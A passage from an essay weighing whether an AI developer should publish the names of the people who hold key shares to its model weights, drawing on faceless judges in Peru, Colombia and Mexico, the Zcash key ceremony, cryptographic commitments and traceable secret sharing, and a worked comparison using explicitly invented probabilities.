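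A defendant can normally object to a biased judge, and the judge can withdraw. Peru abolished both protections in terrorism cases. Even a defendant who learned that his judge was the victim's cousin couldn't have had him removed. Secrecy made objections impractical, but it didn't require a ban on judges withdrawing, because an anonymous judge who recognised the victim's name could have stepped aside without anyone learning who he was.

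Peru replied to the court that its constitution allowed military trials, that international law permits extraordinary measures in an emergency, and that the defence lawyers had participated actively. In its arguments about the tribunal's independence, Peru did not address the judges' anonymity. The best defence of anonymity is in the United Nations record of a 1996 hearing on Peru, which includes the argument that judges who had received threats had helped to make the fight against terrorism ineffective. A judge who expects to be killed isn't impartial either, and a defendant who knows the judge's name may not know that the judge is afraid.

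Cumaraswamy accepted that Colombia's judges were in real danger, but he argued that the need to protect them did not justify taking away a defendant's right to a fair trial. Governments can also protect judges with escorts and armoured cars, which cost more than hiding them behind a mirror but don't stop a defendant from objecting to a judge.

### Mexico tries again

Mexico's 2024 constitutional reform allows anonymous judges in organised-crime cases. Supporters say anonymity would make judges harder to threaten or corrupt. México Evalúa (2025), a policy research group, quotes the official argument that a faceless court would no longer be easy prey for "plata o plomo" (silver or lead), the drug traffickers' offer of a bribe or a bullet. The group replies that faceless judges violate human rights.

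The provision needs an ordinary law to implement it. In September 2025, Integralia's *Reporte electoral judicial* (2025) listed the procedure among pending legislation. The proposal would let the body that administers the courts assess the risk to judges and decide how to protect them. A December press summary from Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN, 2025) relayed a report that the ruling party planned to push the law in the next session of Congress. MVS's *Jueces sin rostro* (2026) reported that lawyers were still warning about its effect on rights and security in February 2026. None of these accounts describes a trial before an anonymous judge, so they provide no evidence of how the procedure works in practice.

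The claim that anonymity protects judges from bribery is weaker than the claim that it protects them from violence. A trafficker needs a judge's name to offer him a bribe, but a corrupt judge can still reveal his identity to a trafficker and ask for one. Outsiders wouldn't know to watch him for sudden wealth, and the same weakness applies to L2BEAT's unnamed signer.

Mexico also differs from Peru and Colombia because its 2024 reform made judges stand for election. Their names have been on ballots, so the state can hide only which of them is hearing a particular case. The equivalent for keyholders would be to publish their names but keep secret which of them took part in each decision.

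### What carries over to keyholders

The argument about bias applies almost unchanged to keyholders. People can't object to a conflict of interest they don't know about, such as a keyholder's investment in the company's main competitor. But an objection would achieve little unless somebody had the power to remove the keyholder. Because Peru banned challenges to its judges, they would have been nearly as hard to remove even if their names had been public.

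A developer that keeps the names secret can still avoid Peru's second mistake by letting keyholders withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. With a 3-of-5 quorum, one or two could withdraw and leave enough people to decide. But this works only for keyholders who recognise their conflicts and are honest about them.

The human rights argument applies much less well to keyholders, because they don't try anyone. An engineer whose request to move the weights is refused may lose a week's work, but he doesn't go to prison, and no treaty gives him a right to know who refused. Members of the public have the most at stake, because they could suffer if the company's leaders misused the model. They have a strong interest in honest keyholders, but they aren't defendants, and somebody else could check the keyholders on their behalf.

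Peru's pardons commission shows that outsiders can sometimes correct anonymous decisions. By studying case files and interviewing prisoners, it could find a conviction unjust without identifying the judges behind the mirror. People who knew the keyholders' names could also look for a motive. Releasing an innocent prisoner after four years was terribly late but still worthwhile, whereas a review of keyholders would have to happen before they unlocked the weights.

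## Arrangements between full publication and full secrecy

A developer can choose something between publishing its keyholders' names, as ICANN does, and hiding them, as Peru did with its judges' names. It can show the names to one body only, publish them after a delay, or publish a code that commits it to the names without revealing them.

### A sealed register

A sealed register hides key holders' names from criminals, journalists and competitors. The company would still know them, as would the regulator or auditor who keeps the register. Regulators of cryptocurrency custodians can already see some staff lists on similar terms.

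The register fails if its keeper doesn't check it in time, so no newcomer should receive a key share until the keeper has had a chance to object. The keeper should also speak to every keyholder, because a dishonest company could submit the names of respectable people who have never heard of the scheme. Each year the keeper could publish, without identifying anyone, how many appointments it opposed, how many seats changed hands, and how many keyholders the company pays.

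The register can also be stolen, as the French tax files showed. Adding a second keeper makes a missed replacement less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each keeper has a 50% chance of missing a bad replacement and a 10% chance of leaking the list in a year. With two independent keepers, the chance that both miss the replacement would fall to 25%, but the chance of a leak that year would rise to 19%.

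### Naming the institution but not the person

The developer could announce that a particular university holds a share of the key and let the university decide who looks after it. The public can then examine the university's ties to the developer, and a kidnapper doesn't learn whom to target. The university still knows who the keyholder is, and the developer usually does too.

Under this arrangement, the institution could quietly replace a keyholder. The head of the university could take the share from a stubborn professor and give it to an obliging one, and the public list would not change. The company could also pressure the university instead of the professor, for example by threatening to withdraw a research grant. A keyholder with no employer would be harder to pressure this way.

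The institution could reduce both risks by promising not to remove anyone for refusing a request and by telling the other keyholders whenever the share passes to someone else. Those keyholders could then question a replacement that the public can't see.

### Naming people after they leave

A developer could publish each keyholder's name when that person hands over their key share. Until then, attackers would not know whom to approach, and a keyholder considering a bribe would know that people would eventually look into her finances. The cryptocurrency Zcash did something similar in October 2016.

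Zcash can hide who paid whom and how much. To set it up, its developers had to create a pair of linked keys, publish one, and make sure nobody ever possessed the other, because anyone who had it could create counterfeit coins undetected. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that six people in different places each made a fragment of the dangerous key, used it on a new computer that had never been connected to a network, and then destroyed it. A counterfeiter would have needed all six fragments, so one honest participant was enough to prevent the fraud.

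Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive, took part and chose the other five. He told two of them that three of their colleagues were called Moses Spears, Fabrice Renault and John Dobbertin. He had invented these names in case someone was eavesdropping on the group or had subverted one of its members. On 23 October, when the ceremony ended, Spears turned out to be Derek Hinch of the security firm NCC Group. Four days later Renault revealed that he was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been sceptical of the ceremony.

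Dobbertin remained unidentified for five and a half years. In April 2022 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor whom the United States had charged with espionage, said in a leaked video that he had been Dobbertin (Locke 2022, *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*). He said he had agreed to help because the plan needed many people, in the hope that at least one would not be compromised.

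The participants took the destruction seriously. Todd did his calculations in a car crossing British Columbia, with the laptop inside a foil-lined box, and later burned the machine with a propane torch. In Colorado a reporter watched people at Wilcox's station destroy its memory chips in a fire pit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*. During the ceremony the reporter's phone had unexpectedly begun playing the participants' conversation. An initial examination found no explanation, but the invented names might have been useful if somebody was listening.

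Delaying publication of the names suited Zcash because the key fragments existed for only a couple of days. Once the participants had destroyed them, a kidnapper who learned the names could not obtain a fragment. But a keyholder for model weights might have a working share for five years. If the company named her only when she left, a journalist could discover a conflict of interest five years too late. Leaders who had misused the model would also have little reason to keep their promise to publish her name.

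A developer could still delay publishing the names of the people who generate its key and hand out the shares, if they do this in a single day and destroy every other copy of the key. Once their names are published, they could say publicly what they saw.

Even for Zcash, secrecy had a drawback. The currency began trading on 28 October, before the company had published most details of the ceremony, so the first buyers had little information to judge it by. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Switzerland, told IEEE Spectrum that only the critical parts of the keys should have needed to be secret, and that something was wrong if the company believed otherwise.

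Publishing the names of the six participants in the Zcash ceremony later did not prove that it had worked. In CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* (2016), Todd insisted that the six could never prove they had not colluded. Wilcox conceded the point and planned to propose an upgrade that would let anyone measure the total number of coins and detect counterfeiting. An AI developer has no similar way to count copies of its weights.

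Todd estimated a 50% to 90% chance that he had finished without being compromised. If each of the six participants independently had a 50% chance of avoiding compromise, an attacker would have had about a 1.6% chance of obtaining every fragment. At 90%, the attacker's chance would have been one in a million. But the participants all used the same specially written software, so one flaw in it might have exposed them all.

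People who distrusted the unknown Dobbertin could rely on any one of the other five. With a 5-of-9 scheme for model weights, outsiders can distrust fewer people, because five keyholders must refuse an improper order to block it.

NCC Group's part in the ceremony also shows what an institution can contribute. It kept its computer in a secure building in Austin and tried to break into a duplicate to see how hard it would be to steal a fragment. But the Zcash company had hired NCC Group, and outsiders could not take that into account while its role was secret.

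### Naming people but not their decisions

A developer could publish its keyholders' names but withhold where they keep their shares and who took part in each decision. IANA publishes only names and countries of residence when it selects the root key's representatives. Hiding a share's location makes the share harder to steal but may not protect the keyholder's family, since a robber who doesn't know where the share is will probably try the house first. The developer could announce that no keyholder keeps a share at home and still keep the shares' locations secret.

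Participation is harder to hide from the company than from the public. Scroll kept its members' signing addresses out of public documents, but its own team had the list. Two common kinds of group signature are little help. An accountable signature shows everyone which members signed, while a private one hides the signers from everyone, even after a fraud.

Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022) describes a signature scheme that lets the public check that enough members of a group approved a request without seeing who they were. A designated tracer with a special key can identify them.

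Suppose five of nine keyholders approve moving the weights. Each signs the request and sends the signature to a combiner, the person or program that assembles the approval. The combiner merges the five signatures into one that identifies the signers, then encrypts it so that only the tracer can read it. The combiner also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the encrypted signature is valid without learning anything else about it. Finally, the combiner signs the whole package. If the approval later looks improper, the tracer can decrypt the signature and identify the five signers.

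In Boneh and Komlo's design, every valid approval contains its own encrypted record of who signed, and dishonest signers can't make the tracer blame somebody who didn't sign. They reject having the combiner keep a log instead, because dishonest signers could persuade the combiner to leave out an entry or could delete it themselves.

The keyholders would still need their key shares, because a signature doesn't decrypt anything. Alternatively, a hardware device could hold the whole key and release it only after checking their signature. That would be less secure, since a company that controlled the device might be able to skip the check.

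Whoever runs the combiner can see who signed. If the company ran it, its leaders could see which four keyholders had not approved a request and pressure them before the next one. An extortionist might also learn whether a victim had obeyed, because the design isn't meant to stop signers from recognising signatures they helped make.

The tracer has even more power. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* notes that the original design does not restrain tracing, and adds hidden witnesses. Boneh and Komlo suggest another safeguard, splitting the tracing key among several parties. They also discuss a weaker tracer that can only confirm or reject a suspected group of signers. With nine keyholders, this limit would make little difference because the tracer could test all 126 possible groups of five.

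The design hides both the signers and the size of the quorum. That makes sense for a company that doesn't want thieves to know how many machines to attack. An AI developer should publish the quorum size anyway, so that outsiders can work out the size of the blocking group.

### Publishing a commitment to each name

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that the developer displays in public. People can't read the name inside, but the developer can't change it without replacing the envelope. To make one, the developer calculates

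c = H(name, salt)

and publishes c. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The salt is a long random number. For a keyholder called Maria Jensen, the developer would hash "Maria Jensen, Denmark, seat 3" together with the salt, publish the result next to seat 3, and give her the salt. Anyone to whom she later shows her name and salt can repeat the calculation and compare the answers.

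The formal definition that Boneh and Komlo use requires a commitment to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that c reveals essentially nothing about the name inside. Binding means that nobody can feasibly find two different names, with any salts, that both fit c.

Without the salt, anyone with a short list of plausible candidates could identify the keyholders from their hashes. An attacker who believed that the keyholders were among 5,000 security experts could hash all 5,000 names in a fraction of a second and see which ones matched. With a 128-bit salt, he would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values for each name. Each keyholder needs a separate salt, since otherwise any one of them could use the shared salt to identify the other eight.

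The developer must also prove when it made each commitment. During the Zcash ceremony, the participants linked all their messages in a chain of hashes, posted it on Twitter and the Internet Archive, and recorded it on the Bitcoin blockchain. A developer that did the same with its commitments could not replace one and later claim that the new version was the original.

Outsiders could then count replacements without knowing any names. If the commitments for four of nine seats changed in one year, they would see that the newcomers were one short of a quorum of five. But because each commitment looks like a random string, they could not tell whether a newcomer was a retired judge or the chief executive's brother-in-law, and so would not know whether their concern about the turnover was justified.

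The company could hide even the replacements by recalculating every commitment with new salts each month, which would change all the strings. To rule this out, it would have to promise to change a string only when the keyholder changed.

A more serious weakness is that the commitment binds the company to a name but doesn't prove that the named person holds a key share. The company could give Jensen's share to someone else and leave her commitment in place. It could also commit to a person who doesn't exist, or to the same person for two seats, since different salts produce different strings. The pseudonyms that L2BEAT accepts on security councils have the same weakness.

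An auditor could look for such tricks by choosing seats at random, asking to see their names and salts, and meeting the people with their shares. If three of nine seats were false, checking two would expose at least one false seat 58% of the time. Checking all nine would be much better, but the auditor would then know every name, as with a sealed register.

With her copy of the salt, Jensen can prove she was a keyholder if she later wants to report an improper order, but a kidnapper could also force her to prove it.

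### Finding out who sold a share

A keyholder can sell a share under any of these arrangements, and ordinary shares don't reliably identify the seller. The dealer who made the shares may have kept copies, so the seller can blame the dealer. A full quorum can also frame the other keyholders. In the 3-of-5 example with the secret number 11, the first three keyholders can reconstruct the curve from their shares, calculate that the other two shares are 7 and 4, and sell those.

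In 2021 Goyal, Song and Srinivasan proposed the first secret-sharing scheme designed to produce evidence against somewho sells their share, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*. They imagine a buyer who advertises a reward for shares and promises that nobody will be able to prove who sold them. Their scheme divides each share into two parts. The dealer, who distributes the shares, doesn't know the first part, so can't use it to frame an honest keyholder. The second part contains a secret that only the dealer knows, which helps the dealer trace a leak. If the dealer obtains the sold material, the scheme may produce evidence that a judge can check.

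*Traceable Secret Sharing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, gives a practical way to trace shares made by Shamir's method. In the 3-of-5 example, suppose the first two keyholders build a program that contains their shares and prints the secret when a buyer enters a third. An investigator who obtains the program can enter invented shares to see how it reacts.

A share in this scheme has a position, from 1 to 5, and a value. The investigator picks a position x, enters two values that differ by 1, and notes how much the box's answer changes. Using remainders after division by 17, as before, the answer changes by 1 at position 3, by 6 at position 4 and by 3 at position 5. She then takes the reciprocal of each change, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by it. These reciprocals are 1, 3 and 6, and the only curve of the right type that passes through them is

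(x − 1)(x − 2)/2

This curve is zero at positions 1 and 2, which identifies the sellers. The box's answers must follow this curve for it to combine the sellers' shares correctly with a third, so its answers reveal the sellers. In the full scheme, the positions are enormous random numbers, so an innocent keyholder is extremely unlikely to match by chance.

The method works only if the sellers are fewer than a quorum. Three sellers could rebuild the key and sell it, and the key would not show who they were. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, covers a related case in which a full quorum sells a program that decrypts messages. If a whistleblower hands over the program, an investigator can trace it to at least one of the people who built it.

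This wouldn't help much with model weights. The traitors could decrypt the weights once and send them to the buyer without ever supplying a program. Boneh and colleagues expect some buyers to reject a decryption service because the sellers would see the information first and might use it themselves. That could deter someone who wants to read sealed bids in an auction, but a buyer of model weights may not care if the sellers keep a copy.

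*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that sellers could easily build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and proposed stronger schemes. A box could also compare each share with public records and not respond if the share looked like a test. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by hiding test shares among the real ones from the start. Its prototype traced leaks in 0.23 to 78 seconds for groups of 32 to 256 people, so speed would not be an obstacle for a group of nine.

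At least one proposal concerns AI directly. OwnYourAI's *TCSS*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes hospitals and a cloud company that share the key to a medical model. If a pirate version of the diagnostic service appeared online, an investigator could query it and trace the leaked key shares. This wouldn't work if a spy agency used the stolen model privately, because investigators would have no access to it.

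Tracing also can't show why a share left its holder's possession. A keyholder whose share turned up in a pirate's box might have given it up for a bribe or to protect a threatened child.

### Who must then be trusted

These arrangements reduce what the public has to take on trust from the company, but they give other people power over the keyholders.

| Role | What the person knows or controls | How the person could abuse it |
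|---|---|---|
| Keeper of a sealed register | Every name | Leak the list or ignore a bad replacement |
| Combiner of signatures | Who approved each request | Tell the leaders who did not approve |
| Tracer of signatures | A key that identifies past signers | Look without good reason, or refuse to look after a fraud |
| Dealer of ordinary key shares | The whole key, at least briefly | Keep a copy |
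| Tracer of sold shares | In most schemes, a secret tracing key | Protect a guilty keyholder |

The dealer is the most dangerous, because a dealer who secretly kept a copy of the key could use it without the quorum. The combiner is less dangerous because, in Boneh and Komlo's design, someone who stole the combiner's key could learn who had signed but could not forge an approval or frame anyone.

Several people can share some of these roles. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single tracer of sold shares with a group whose members must cooperate, and lets anyone verify the result. This is an improvement, although a group of keyholders might be reluctant to investigate its own members.

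If the company filled all these roles itself, it would know everything the cryptography hid from the public. A regulator or court could hold the signature-tracing key instead, and an independent organisation could run the combiner.

### A comparison with invented numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose there are nine keyholders and any five can unlock the weights. In a given year, each has a 5% chance of being compromised (bribed, robbed or coerced) if the names are secret and a 15% chance if they are public. The risks are independent. If p is the risk to one keyholder, the chance that attackers compromise exactly j of the nine is

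C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from nine. Adding the results for j = 5 to 9 gives the risk to the quorum.

If each key holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that exactly five of the nine are compromised is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 0.0032%. Including the chance of six or more brings the total to 0.0033%. If each key holder's risk is 15%, the total is 0.56%. Tripling the risk to each person therefore makes the risk to the quorum about 170 times as large. The chance that attackers could block access is the same, because blocking a 5-of-9 scheme also takes five people.

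A secret list may leak. If there is a 30% chance that it does, and the keyholders then face the same danger as named ones, the risk under secrecy is

0.7 × 0.0033% + 0.3 × 0.56% = 0.17%

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a leak. Publishing the names adds 0.56% − 0.17%, or about 0.39 percentage points.

The benefit of publication depends on q, the yearly chance that the company's leaders try to replace enough keyholders to control the quorum. Suppose outsiders or employees would catch and stop 20% of attempts if the list were secret and 80% if it were public. Publication then lowers the yearly chance of a takeover by 0.6q. It is safer than secrecy when 0.6q exceeds 0.39%, or when q exceeds about 0.65%, which is roughly one attempt every 150 years.

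This threshold assumes that a takeover by the leaders would be as harmful as theft or coercion by outsiders. If a takeover were ten times as harmful, naming the keyholders would be safer when q exceeded 0.065%. If it were a tenth as harmful, q would have to exceed 6.5%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Quorum risk, named | Quorum risk, unnamed | Naming is safer if q exceeds |
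|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56% | 0.17% | 0.65% |
| The secret list never leaks | 0.56% | 0.003% | 0.93% |
| The secret list leaks 90% of the time | 0.56% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| A named keyholder's risk is 10% | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| A named keyholder's risk is 25% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Publication catches only 40% of attempts | 0.56% | 0.17% | 2.0% |
| An organised group attacks one year in ten | 7.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% |

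The threshold depends most on how dangerous it is to be named. Reducing that risk from 15% to 10%, perhaps with better home security, lowers the threshold to less than a sixth of its original value, whereas guaranteeing that a secret list never leaks raises it by less than half.

In the last row, the risks to keyholders are no longer independent. In nine years out of ten, each named keyholder has a 10% chance of being compromised. In the tenth year, an organised group pursues all of them and the chance rises to 60%, so the average is still 15%. Unnamed keyholders face a third of these risks, for an average of 5%. In a year when the group is active, it would have a 73% chance of compromising at least five named keyholders. Naming would be safer only if q exceeded 8.4%.

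Some shared risks hardly affect the threshold. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a flaw in the approval software compromises all nine keyholders at once, as happened to Liquid's operators. That would add about one percentage point to the risk whether or not the names were public, so the difference between the two options would barely change.

The same method applies to a sealed register. Suppose the list is 40% likely to leak, because more people have seen it, but the keeper would catch 60% of attempted takeovers. The risk from outsiders is then 0.23%. The register is safer than complete secrecy if q is above 0.14%, and safer than a public list if q is below about 1.7%. But if the keeper caught only 20% of attempts, the same as with no register, the greater chance of a leak would make the register less safe than complete secrecy at every value of q.

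A developer could also name only five of the nine keyholders. Every unlock would then need at least one named person, because the other four can't form a quorum. If the hidden names never leaked, the risk from outsiders would be about 0.09%, compared with 0.56% when all nine are public. With a 30% chance of a leak, it would be 0.23%, the same as for the register. Outsiders could check that the five named keyholders were independent and could together block the company. But leaders who had quietly filled the four hidden seats with allies would need to win over only one of the five.
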